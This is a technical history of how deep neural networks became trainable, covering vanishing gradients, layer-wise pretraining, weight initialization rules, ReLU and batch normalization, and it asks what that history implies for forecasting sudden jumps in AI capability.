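# How deep networks became trainable, and what that history suggests about sudden jumps in AI capability

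## Why networks with many layers would not train

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, underlies today's language models, image recognizers and speech systems. Researchers had a general method for training multi-layer networks by 1986, but for the next twenty years their results usually got worse once a network had more than two or three layers. Between 2006 and 2015, a handful of simple changes removed this obstacle. Computers also became far faster and datasets far larger over those years, so people still disagree about what made the difference. The dispute matters for forecasts of AI because, if a few simple ideas turned a failing technology into a working one, some future idea might do the same, and quickly.

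### What a network is and how it learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the first layer has one weight for each pixel. It multiplies each brightness by the matching weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to the sum. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer has ten outputs, one for each digit. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers. Without the activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding. For decades the usual choice was the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

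Training starts from random weights. For each example image, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, as a single number. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. To lower the loss, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each entry from its weight (new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient), and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples.

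The gradient for a weight deep inside the network is hard to compute because changing that weight alters everything above it. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule of calculus. It starts at the output and works backwards, computing the error signal at each layer from the error signal at the layer above. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk, researchers discussed adjusting parameters by calculus in 1962, applied it to networks with more than one layer in 1967, and took it up widely only after a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

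### Why researchers wanted depth

Researchers were drawn to deep networks partly because of the brain. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) pointed to the primate visual system, which detects edges first, then simple shapes, then more complex ones. A network with many layers could in principle learn such a hierarchy by itself, whereas engineers had been designing the intermediate steps by hand.

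Depth also seemed mathematically unnecessary, because theorems show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as one likes. But Bengio and LeCun (2007) noted in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that these theorems don't establish how many units are needed, and that deep networks can represent some families of functions with far fewer units. The standard illustration is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For 20 bits, a chain of 19 two-bit comparisons is enough, while a two-level logical formula (an OR of many ANDs) needs 524,288 terms.

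In practice, according to Bengio, researchers reported good results with one or two hidden layers, and deeper networks consistently did worse. In August 2006, Yann LeCun, who had built some of the most successful networks of the period, asked on a lecture slide whether backpropagation could be done with lots of layers, and answered "NO!" (LeCun 2006).

In this report, a network is trainable if gradient descent can reduce its error on the training data to a useful level in acceptable time. A fix is a change of method that lets networks train at a depth or size where they previously failed.

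### How the gradient shrinks

Write h₀ for the input and hₖ for the outputs of layer k. Each layer computes

zₖ = Wₖ hₖ₋₁, then hₖ = f(zₖ)

where Wₖ is the matrix of that layer's weights and f is the activation function. (Real networks also add a constant to each sum, which changes nothing here.) Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs of the last of n layers. The chain rule gives the error signal at the first layer:

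δ₁ = D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ W₃ᵀ D₃ ··· Wₙᵀ Dₙ g

Each diagonal matrix Dₖ holds the activation function's slopes at layer k, and the ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Multiplying δ₁ by the input gives the gradient for the first layer's weights. So the signal that reaches the bottom of the network is a product with roughly one matrix per layer, each made of a layer's slopes and weights.

A signal multiplied by a factor at every layer rarely stays near its original size. If each factor halves the signal, twenty layers shrink it to about a millionth, while factors that enlarge it by half multiply it by more than 3,000. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients.

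Gradients normally vanish in deep networks that use the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is σ(1 − σ), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when σ is one half. Suppose a network has one unit per layer and every weight equals 1. Each layer then multiplies the gradient by at most 0.25 as it passes backward, so after ten layers less than a millionth of it remains (0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095).

Real layers have many units, so the signal travels along many paths at once, and the contributions partly cancel because some weights are positive and others negative. For random weights of typical size s and layers of m units, the factor per layer is at most about 0.25 × s × √m. With 100 units and weights around 0.1, this limit is 0.25, the same as in the one-unit chain. Larger weights raise the limit, but they also produce larger sums, which push the sigmoid to its flat ends, where the slope is close to zero.

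As a result, the top layers learn while the bottom layers stay close to their random starting weights. The top layers then have to work from an input that the lower layers have scrambled. Hochreiter (1998) pointed out in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* that raising the learning rate does not help, because it enlarges every step by the same factor and leaves the ratio between near and distant signals unchanged.

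### Who found this out, and when

Sepp Hochreiter had worked out the problem seven years earlier, as a student. In *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), his German-language diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, he asked why recurrent networks took so long to learn. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own outputs back in as inputs. Drawing a separate copy of the network for each time step turns it into an ordinary layered network whose layers all share the same weights. An error that travels back fifty steps must therefore pass through fifty layers. Hochreiter noted that the analysis also applied to networks without feedback, provided they had enough layers.

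In the thesis, Hochreiter wrote the product above as a sum over paths and concluded that it shrinks or grows exponentially, depending on the weights. He also put in realistic values from his experiments, where the units' outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, giving an average slope of 0.22, and the weights started with an average size of 0.1. With these values, the signal along any single path lost about 98 percent of its strength at every step. He saw the opposite failure in networks where he held some weights fixed. The other weights often grew until they overflowed the computer's number format, and a very small learning rate only delayed this. Exploding gradients turned out to be the easier problem to treat. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) analysed and tested one simple remedy, capping the size of the gradient, in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*.

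Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, asked what a recurrent network needs in order to remember a single bit. It has to hold the bit for any length of time, random input must not erase it, and gradient descent has to be able to find the right weights. They tested a single unit that feeds back into itself, with three informative inputs at the start of a sequence and noise after that. Such a unit can store the bit if its feedback weight is above 1, because it then has two stable states and small disturbances die away. But training it became extremely difficult as the sequences got longer.

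Their theorem explains why. A state is stable when the system shrinks small disturbances, including small changes in early inputs. This shrinking protects the memory from noise, but it also makes the influence of early inputs on the final error fall exponentially. The gradient measures that influence, so it falls exponentially too. A network that stores information this way can be robust to noise or efficiently trainable, but not both.

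Bengio and his co-authors tried giving each weight its own learning rate, scaled by the local curvature of the loss, so that weights with weak signals would take larger steps. This consistently beat plain backpropagation but still failed more and more as the time span grew. Simulated annealing, a random search that ignores gradients, did well on all their test problems but took at least ten times as long as the other methods. They concluded only that gradient descent becomes "increasingly inefficient" over long spans, not that it cannot work. In their conclusion, they also remarked that related problems "may occur" in ordinary deep networks, but they went no further. Their caution was reasonable, because a recurrent network multiplies by the same weights at every step, whereas a layered network has a separate matrix for each layer, and a designer can choose each one.

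In Hochreiter's 1998 experiments, a network had to recall the first symbol of a sequence at its end. With a gap of 4 steps, a standard gradient method succeeded in 78 percent of trials at its best setting, after about a million training sequences. With a gap of 10 steps, it never succeeded, even after five million. Long short-term memory, a redesigned network that Hochreiter had developed with Jürgen Schmidhuber to keep the error signal constant, succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences.

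### The network that did train

Convolutional networks were one family of deep networks that worked all along. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained one with four hidden layers to read digits from American postcodes. Each unit in the first hidden layer took input from a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels, and all the units in a group shared weights, so that the group detected one feature across the whole image. The second and fourth hidden layers averaged neighbouring values to make the picture coarser. Because of the weight sharing, the network's 98,442 connections had only 2,578 independent parameters.

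Training took about three days on a Sun workstation, with 30 passes through 9,840 images. The network then misread 1.1 percent of those images and 3.4 percent of new ones. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's technology to process cheques.

The reasons this network could be trained are partly guesswork, since Le Cun and colleagues did not report the size of the gradient at each layer. It had only four hidden layers, and two of them did little more than average their inputs. Its values also ranged from −1 to +1, as they do with tanh, a function related to the sigmoid but with a slope at zero of 1 instead of 0.25. The network showed that backpropagation could train more than two hidden layers, but not that it could train twenty or fifty.

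### Failures that look alike

Le Cun and colleagues had a different reason for limiting the connections. They wrote that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly". A network can reach almost zero training error and still do badly on new images because it has fitted chance patterns in the training set. This can happen even when its gradients are healthy. More data and fewer free parameters help with this problem, but not with vanishing gradients.

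Training can also stall for reasons other than a gradient that fades with depth. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) describes one. Because the sigmoid's outputs are always positive, they can push the top hidden layer into saturation, the flat part of the curve, soon after training starts. The loss then stays on a plateau until the units slowly leave saturation. Small slopes also cause this stall, but the problem is in one layer near the output and can clear by itself. Training can stall even when the gradient signal isn't weak. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (2021), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives an example with two datasets that a network can represent equally easily. In one, a straight line already separates the classes fairly well, and gradient descent settles on that line and has trouble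 leaving it for the better, more complicated answer.

Telling these failures apart requires the training error, the error on new data and the size of the gradient at each layer. The usual summary of the years before 2006, that deeper networks gave "poorer results", includes none of these measurements. Those results could have come from vanishing gradients, from plateaus that longer training would have crossed, or from too little data, and the cause may well have differed between laboratories. Much of the later argument over what made deep learning work comes from people having different failures in mind.

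### Fixes or compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per connection per example, two to produce the output and four to send the error back. By that estimate, training the 1989 digit network took roughly 170 billion operations. The signal-processing chip on which Le Cun and colleagues later ran the finished network could have done that many in about two hours at its peak speed.

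A capability jump is an improvement in performance that is large compared with the previous trend. Its size is the number of years the trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. If the error rate on a test has been falling by 2 percentage points a year and a new system cuts it by 10 points at once, the jump is five years. This measure depends on a good estimate of the trend, which two or three noisy data points can't provide.

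The vanishing gradient gives some support both to those who credit better methods and to those who credit scale. With ten sigmoid layers, the first layer learns about a million times too slowly. Making that up with faster computers would take twenty doublings of speed, whereas a change that raised the factor by which each layer multiplies the gradient from 0.25 to about 1 would remove the deficit at once. With five layers the deficit is only about a thousandfold, which faster machines can plausibly overcome. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that the fixes, smaller starting weights and a simpler activation function, look obvious now but took decades to find. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the period in the newsletter Understanding AI, emphasizes scale. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, differed little in design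 from LeCun's networks of the 1990s but had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in one that LeCun described in 1998.

Whether this change could have been predicted depends on whether fixes or more compute ended the failure. If fixes did, the computers of the day may have been capable of more than anyone was getting out of them, and a forecaster watching only hardware would have had no warning. If compute did, forecasters should have been able to see the change coming years ahead from the falling price of an operation, and they should be able to see the next one the same way.

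## Pretraining, initial weights and activation functions, 2006 to 2012

The first fix, layer-wise pretraining, worked around the weak error signal by training a network one layer at a time. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained each layer to model the output of the layer below it, so no error had to travel down from the top. They then adjusted all the layers together. (Pretraining in today's language models, by contrast, trains all the layers at once.) Within a few years researchers were dropping layer-wise pretraining for tasks with plenty of labelled data, because better initial weights and a simpler activation function let them train the whole network directly.

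### Training one layer at a time

Hinton's building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with two layers. The visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and the hidden units come to represent patterns in it. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions, and units within a layer do not connect to each other. A hidden unit is either on or off, and the probability that it switches on is the sigmoid of its summed input.

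The training procedure, called contrastive divergence, needs no labels:

1. Put a training image on the visible units and let each hidden unit switch on or off.
2. For each weight, record whether the two units it connects are on together.
3. Run the machine backwards, so that the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the image, then update the hidden units from that reconstruction.
4. Record again which pairs are on together.
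5. Change each weight in proportion to the difference between the two records.

As a formula, the change in the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j is

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

where ε is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for how often the two units are on together. The rule strengthens connections that fit real images and weakens connections that fit only the machine's own reconstructions. Once the two agree on average, the weights stop changing. Nothing in the formula refers to any other layer, so it works equally well at the bottom of a tall stack.

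To build the stack, Hinton and his co-authors froze the first machine's weights, ran every training image through it, and used the hidden units' activity as training data for a second machine. They repeated this for the next layer. They also proved that adding a layer never lowers a certain bound on the probability that the model gives to the data, provided that the layers are of equal size and are trained with an exact but much slower rule. They acknowledged that this guarantee does not hold with contrastive divergence.

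They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. Layer-wise training took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz processor and gave a test error of 2.49 percent. The network could already classify at this stage because its top layer received the labels along with the features from below. They then fine-tuned all the layers together, using alternating upward and downward passes instead of backpropagation. After about a week of training in total, the error was 1.25 percent.

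The best ordinary backpropagation networks in Hinton and colleagues' comparison had error rates of 1.51 percent with two hidden layers and 1.53 percent with one. A support vector machine, the leading rival method of the time, had an error rate of 1.4 percent. All these methods treated the image as a list of numbers, with no information about which pixels were neighbours. Convolutional networks, which use the layout of the image, had already reached 0.95 percent.

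So the pretrained network made 26 fewer mistakes in 10,000 images than the better backpropagation network. In the same comparison, careful tuning of backpropagation had gained about five times as much. An earlier backpropagation network had an error of 2.95 percent, and one with a different shape, smaller initial weights, a different loss function and gentler learning had an error of 1.53 percent.

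A year later, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, found that restricted Boltzmann machines were not essential. They obtained similar results with autoencoders, which are ordinary networks that learn to reproduce their own input. For an input x, an autoencoder computes a code h and then a reconstruction x̂:

h = σ(b + Wᵀx), then x̂ = σ(c + Wh)

where b and c are lists of constants. Gradient descent adjusts W, b and c to bring x̂ close to x, and the error passes through only two layers on the way. The researchers then discarded the reconstruction step, used the codes as input for the next autoencoder, and continued to three hidden layers. Finally they added an output layer and trained the whole network on the labels with ordinary backpropagation. This last stage was the same procedure that had disappointed people for twenty years, and only the starting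 weights differed.

They compared five ways of starting, all on MNIST. In a second round they cut the top hidden layer to 20 units.

| Starting point | Training error | Test error | Training error, 20-unit top layer | Test error, 20-unit top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machines | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoders | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Layers pretrained one by one on labels | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
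| Random weights | 0.004% | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| Random weights, one hidden layer | 0.004% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The test errors in the first round match the common belief at the time. With random initial weights, the deep network did worse than the shallow one, and with pretraining it did better. But even with random initial weights, gradient descent trained the deep network to classify almost every training image correctly. The network was therefore trainable in the strict sense, and its weakness was accuracy on new images.

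Bengio and colleagues called this result "troubling" because they believed that pretraining helped mainly with optimization, meaning that it reduced the training error. They suggested that the top two layers act as a shallow network, large enough to fit the training set even when the lower layers pass up a scrambled version of the image. They tested this idea by limiting the top layer to 20 units, too few to do all the fitting alone. Without pretraining, the training error rose about 150-fold, to 0.59 percent, while with pretraining it stayed at zero. This supports their explanation, though the higher training error was still low and the network's test error fell slightly.

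Another limitation of pretraining without labels is that the structure it finds in the inputs may have little to do with what the network needs to predict. Bengio and colleagues also tried to predict the monthly return on cotton futures from past prices. A deep network with no pretraining had an error of 43.0 percent. Pretraining with units designed for on-off data gave 45.0 percent, and units suited to continuous values gave 35.8 percent. Also using the labels during pretraining lowered the error to 31.4 percent.

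### Why pretraining helped

The Montreal group returned to the question with much larger experiments. For *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used months of computing time on a cluster to train up to 400 copies of each MNIST network from different random starts. Without pretraining, test error rose beyond two hidden layers, results varied more between starts as depth increased, and networks with five hidden layers failed to converge. With pretraining, error fell steadily up to four hidden layers, then rose at five.

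The simplest explanation would be that pretraining leaves the weights at a better size. Researchers tested this by pretraining a network, recording the distribution of the weights in each layer, and drawing new weights independently from the same distributions. The new weights had the right sizes but none of the learned patterns. With two hidden layers, the average error was 1.77 percent from standard random weights, 1.69 percent from the redrawn weights, and 1.37 percent from pretraining, so size accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. With one hidden layer, the redrawn weights did worse than the standard ones.

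The two remaining explanations were that pretraining helped optimization, as Bengio and colleagues had argued, and that it acted as a regularizer, meaning something that steers training towards solutions that work on new data, often with a worse fit to the training data. Pretraining should lower training error under the first explanation and raise it under the second.

Most of the MNIST experiments pointed to regularization. When Erhan and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss, the pretrained ones had a lower test loss. In networks with several hidden layers, pretraining often left the final training loss higher. It also hurt performance when the layers were small, as one would expect of a regularizer, because it further restricts a network that already has little flexibility. They then repeated the experiment with the 20-unit top layer, which had originally used early stopping,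 a common precaution against overfitting that also affects training error. When training ran longer, the pretrained networks ended with higher training error and lower test error than the networks without pretraining, which removed the main evidence for the optimization view. Standard regularizers, which penalize large weights, gave far less benefit than pretraining.

They then removed the shortage of data by randomly distorting MNIST digits, which let them produce as many new examples as they wanted, and trained on 10 million. A regularizer should matter less as the data grows, because there are fewer chance patterns to overfit, but the advantage of pretraining did not shrink. The pretrained network they checked also had a lower error on the examples it had trained on, as the optimization view predicts. Without pretraining, networks with three hidden layers did worse than networks with one,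 even with this much data.

To reconcile these results, they examined the order in which a network sees its examples. They replaced one million of the 10 million examples at a time and measured how much the trained network changed. Replacing the first million had more effect than replacing those in the middle. (The last million also had a large effect, because the learning rate never fell.) They proposed that the weights grow during training, which makes the network more strongly nonlinear and harder to move far by small steps, so that early training fixes the region where it ends up. Pretraining would then choose that region. The same starting point mainly improves generalization when there are few labels, and also lowers training error when there are many. They conceded that the contradiction between the two sets of results "appears, on the surface, unresolved".

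All of these experiments compared pretraining only with sigmoid networks whose random initial weights followed the usual rule of the time. Part of pretraining's advantage could therefore have come from that rule being a bad one.

### How large the first weights should be

In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Glorot and Bengio investigated what was going wrong in ordinary training, without pretraining. Besides the saturation described earlier, they found a problem of scale that follows from simple arithmetic.

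Take a unit with n inputs that computes the sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ. If the weights are random, independent of each other and of the inputs, and have mean zero, then

Var(z) = n · Var(w) · E[x²]

where E[x²] is the average squared input. The variance grows with the number of inputs because each one adds its own random contribution.

Suppose a unit has 500 inputs with mean zero and variance 1, and weights that also have variance 1. The weighted sum of the inputs then has a variance of 500, so its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 22. The tanh function is almost flat beyond 3 in either direction, with a slope below 0.01. About nine sums in ten fall in this flat region, so training stalls from the start. Dividing every weight by the square root of 500 reduces the variance of the weights to 1/500 and the standard deviation of the sums to 1. The slope of tanh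 is 1 at zero and 0.42 at 1, so gradients can pass through the unit.

Now stack the layers. For small inputs tanh hardly changes its input, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about n · Var(w), and L layers of equal width multiply it by (n · Var(w))^L. Only one choice keeps this steady at every depth:

Var(w) = 1/n

The usual practice was to draw weights uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. These weights have a variance of 1/(3n), so each layer cuts the signal's variance to a third. After five layers, the signal's standard deviation is about a sixteenth of its original size.

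The same reasoning applies to the error signal on its way back. A unit in a lower layer receives a weighted sum of the errors of all the units it feeds. If there are n_out of them, the variance of the error changes by a factor of n_out · Var(w), and a steady backward signal needs Var(w) = 1/n_out. The forward pass needs 1/n_in, where n_in is the number of inputs. A layer with different numbers of inputs and outputs cannot satisfy both, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

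Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

For a layer with 500 inputs and 100 outputs, the forward pass requires a weight variance of 0.002, the backward pass requires 0.01, and the rule gives about 0.0033. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the rule reduces to 1/n.

When Glorot and Bengio measured the gradients in an untrained tanh network with the old initial weights, the error signal shrank on its way down, but the gradients for the weights were about the same size in every layer. This surprised them at first, though their formulas explain it. The gradient for a weight is the error signal multiplied by the weight's input. In these networks the inputs shrink towards the top while the errors shrink towards the bottom, so the product stays about the same. The usual account, in which the top layers learn while the bottom layers barely change, fits sigmoid networks better, because sigmoid outputs stay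 around one half however weak the incoming signal is. An untrained tanh network whose weights are too small has weak gradients in every layer. Differences between the layers appeared during training, especially with the old initial weights.

To test the rule, they trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. One task used artificial images of one or two overlapping shapes, which a program could generate without limit, so overfitting could not explain bad results. With tanh units, the new rule cut the error on this task from 27.15 to 15.60 percent. The error fell less on the other tasks, from 1.76 to 1.64 percent on MNIST, from 55.9 to 52.92 percent on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), and from 70.58 to 68.57 percent on shrunken images from the ImageNet collection. A sigmoid network with the old weights got 82.61 percent of the shape images wrong, which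 was not much better than guessing among the nine possible answers.

They also tried softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which resembles tanh but flattens out more gradually. Its error on the shapes was 16.27 percent with the old weights and 16.06 percent with the new ones, so changing the activation function removed nearly all of the problem the new weights were meant to solve.

### Rectified linear units

The activation function that researchers settled on was simpler still. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes

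f(z) = max(0, z)

A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 when its summed input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Along a path of active units, the slopes therefore don't shrink the error signal, whereas the slopes of sigmoid units would shrink it at every layer. No error signal passes back through an inactive unit.

This works because different inputs activate different units. With random initial weights, about half the units in a layer are active for any given image. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, pointed out that the output is a linear function of the input once the set of active units is fixed, and that gradients flow well along the active paths. The nonlinearity comes entirely from which units are active. ReLU also takes less computation, since it needs no exponential. However, the weights can still shrink or enlarge the signal at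 every layer.

ReLU units can also stop learning, and researchers call such units dead. This can happen when a large update pushes the constant in a unit's sum so low that the sum is negative for every training example. The unit then always outputs zero, and because its slope is zero, the gradient for its weights is zero too. It can recover only if changes in the layers below happen to make its sum positive again.

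Glorot and colleagues worried that these hard zeros might block learning, so they compared ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve of similar shape whose slope never reaches zero. Without pretraining, ReLU had the lower test error on all four of their image datasets. Their explanation was that zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer stay active. In a separate experiment with 200 networks on MNIST, accuracy held up until about 85 percent of the units' outputs were zero.

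Another remedy is to give the negative side a small slope, such as 0.01, so that some gradient always gets through. *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Maas, Hannun and Ng, 2013) used this approach, called the leaky ReLU. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that it made a negligible difference to accuracy in those original experiments. Letting the network learn the slope worked better for He's team at Microsoft, reducing the error of a 14-layer image classifier from 33.82 to 32.64 percent. Dead units seem to have been a smaller problem in practice than the theory suggests, at least in these networks.

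Early evidence for ReLU came from several lines of research. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) credited Jarrett and colleagues with finding in 2009 that rectifying functions, including ReLU, improved convolutional networks. Nair and Hinton wanted better units for pretraining, which ReLU later helped make unnecessary. The on-off units of a restricted Boltzmann machine can express very little, so they imagined replacing each one with an infinite series of copies with the same weights but steadily higher thresholds. The stronger the input, the more copies switch on, and for an input z their expected total is almost exactly log(1 + eᶻ). A ReLU with added noise approximates this total and is fast to compute.

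The main test used NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, with 291,600 training images in six categories. With one hidden layer of 4,000 units and no pretraining, the test error was 17.8 percent for ReLU and 23.0 percent for the older units. Pretraining reduced these to 16.5 and 18.7 percent, so ReLU without pretraining beat the older units with pretraining. Adding a second hidden layer barely changed ReLU's error without pretraining (17.6 percent), but pretraining both layers reduced it to 15.2 percent. On a second task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, ReLU was ahead by one to three percentage points, but the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

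ReLU cut the error by about five points even in a network with a single hidden layer, where gradients have hardly any depth in which to vanish. Some of its benefit must therefore come from something other than passing gradients through many layers, which matters when interpreting its later success. Nair and Hinton suggested that ReLU keeps information about relative intensity. If an image becomes twice as bright, every active unit's output doubles (when the constants are zero), whereas an on-off unit can only be on or off.

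### Why pretraining fell out of use

Glorot and colleagues compared the two fixes directly by training networks with ReLU and with tanh, each from pretrained and from random weights. Most of the networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, but those for NORB had two larger layers. The table gives their test errors, ordered by the number of labelled training examples.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | ReLU, pretrained | ReLU, random | tanh, pretrained | tanh, random |
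|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% | 1.16% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% | 50.79% | 52.62% |
| NORB (toys) | 233,172 | 16.46% | 16.40% | 17.66% | 19.29% |
| NISTP (distorted characters) | 81.9 million | 32.86% | 32.64% | 35.89% | 36.46% |

Pretraining helped tanh networks on every dataset. It helped ReLU networks on the two small datasets but made no useful difference on the two large ones.

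This seems to conflict with Erhan and colleagues' finding that the advantage of pretraining lasted through 10 million examples, but their networks used sigmoid units. A plausible explanation is that pretraining helped in two ways. It supplied knowledge about the inputs, which matters when labels are scarce, and it gave networks a better starting point, which matters at any amount of data. ReLU and better initial weights provided the second benefit without pretraining, and large labelled datasets made the first less valuable. No single experiment tested this explanation in full, since the two groups used different data as well as different units.

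ReLU networks also worked without pretraining in speech recognition. Maas and colleagues trained them on 300 hours of recorded conversation with simple methods and improved accuracy by 2 percentage points. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* reports that very deep ReLU networks trained from random weights made fewer word errors than sigmoid networks of the same shape. These experiments, done at Google, ran on several hundred machines, so the networks had a great deal of compute as well as a better activation function.

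Another reason to drop pretraining was the extra computation and tuning it required. In Erhan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, it took 50 passes through the data for every layer, in addition to 50 passes for the whole network, and it had its own learning rate and other settings to tune. Researchers had little reason to do this extra work once pretraining no longer improved results. AlexNet, the winning image network in 2012, used ReLU and simple random initial weights. Glorot and colleagues noted that pretraining was still useful where labels were scarce and unlabelled data was plentiful.

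### A missing factor of two

The 2010 rule for initial weights assumed that the activation function leaves small signals almost unchanged, which is true of tanh but not of ReLU. For a few years this mattered little, because networks were not deep enough for the error to build up. AlexNet had eight layers with weights, and its designers drew most of the initial weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. But the VGG team at Oxford, and later He and colleagues, found that networks with more than about eight convolutional layers had trouble converging from weights drawn this way. The VGG team avoided the problem by training a shallower network first and using its weights to start the deeper one.

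He and colleagues redid the derivation for ReLU. Let y be the sum computed by a unit in the previous layer. If the weights are symmetric around zero, y is positive half the time and negative half the time. ReLU keeps the positive half and sets the rest to zero, so the average squared output is half of what it would have been:

E[x²] = ½ Var(y)

Putting this into the formula for the variance of a sum gives

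Var(next y) = ½ · n · Var(w) · Var(y)

The signal stays steady when ½ · n · Var(w) = 1, which gives the rule

Var(w) = 2/n

The backward pass also has a factor of one half, because the slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so on average half of the squared error signal passes through. Here n counts outputs instead of inputs. He and colleagues showed that either version is enough, because if one signal stays steady, the other changes only by a ratio of layer sizes, which does not grow exponentially with depth. For a leaky ReLU with slope a on the negative side, the factor becomes ½(1 + a²). Setting a to 0 gives a weight variance of 2/n, and setting it to 1 makes the unit linear and gives 1/n again.

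The difference between 1/n and 2/n matters little in a single layer, but in a stack of ReLU layers the missing factor of 2 halves the signal's variance at every layer. After 30 layers the variance has fallen by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, and the spread (standard deviation) by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. After 22 layers the spread has fallen by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The same kind of calculation explains why drawing initial weights with a fixed spread causes trouble. For a VGG network with ten convolutional layers, He and colleagues calculated that a spread of 0.01 makes the gradient near the bottom about 17,000 times smaller than it would be under their rule.

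They compared the two rules on ImageNet, using 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A 14-layer network had nearly the same error under both, 33.90 percent with the older rule and 33.82 percent with the new one. A 22-layer network also trained under both, though its error started to fall earlier with the new rule. A 30-layer network trained with the new rule but stalled completely with the older one. The researchers confirmed that gradients were vanishing in the stalled network, and more passes through the data did not help.

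The 22-layer and 30-layer networks also differed in width, so the experiment does not show the exact depth at which the old rule fails. It does show how abruptly a fix of this kind can start to matter. In an ablation, researchers remove one component to measure what it contributes. Removing the factor of two at 14 layers would have made a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the 30-layer network did not train without it.

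The rule also needed more manual adjustment than its derivation suggests. Kaiming He and colleagues did not normalize their pixel values, which ranged from about −128 to 128, so they gave the last three layers smaller initial weights than the formula called for.

The 30-layer network did train, but its error was 38.56 percent, almost five points higher than the 14-layer network's. Kaiming He and colleagues also added three to nine layers to their 22-layer network. Both training and test error were worse during the first 20 passes, and they ran out of time to train further. They suggested that they might be adding depth in the wrong way, or that the task was too simple to need it. For their best model, they made the network wider instead.

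## Normalization and residual connections, 2015 to 2026

Good initial weights give the signal in every layer a sensible size when training starts, but the size can drift as the weights change. Batch normalization, which two Google researchers introduced in February 2015, rescales the signals at every training step. Residual connections followed later that year and let networks grow from about 30 layers to more than 150. Today's large language models still use some version of both. The original explanation of batch normalization failed a direct test in 2018, and researchers still disagree about why residual connections work.

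### Batch normalization

Gradient descent normally processes a small group of examples, called a mini-batch, at each step. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, used the mini-batch to rescale each unit's summed input before it reaches the activation function. If a unit's sums for the m examples are x₁ to xₘ, the algorithm has four lines:

1. Compute the mean: μ = (x₁ + ... + xₘ) / m
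2. Compute the variance: σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + ... + (xₘ − μ)²) / m
3. Normalize each sum: x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)
4. Scale and shift it: yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. After line 3, the values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This normalization alone would keep a sigmoid's inputs in the nearly straight middle part of its curve, so line 4 adds two parameters per unit, γ and β, which gradient descent adjusts along with the weights. If the original values were best, the network could restore them by setting γ to σ and β to μ.

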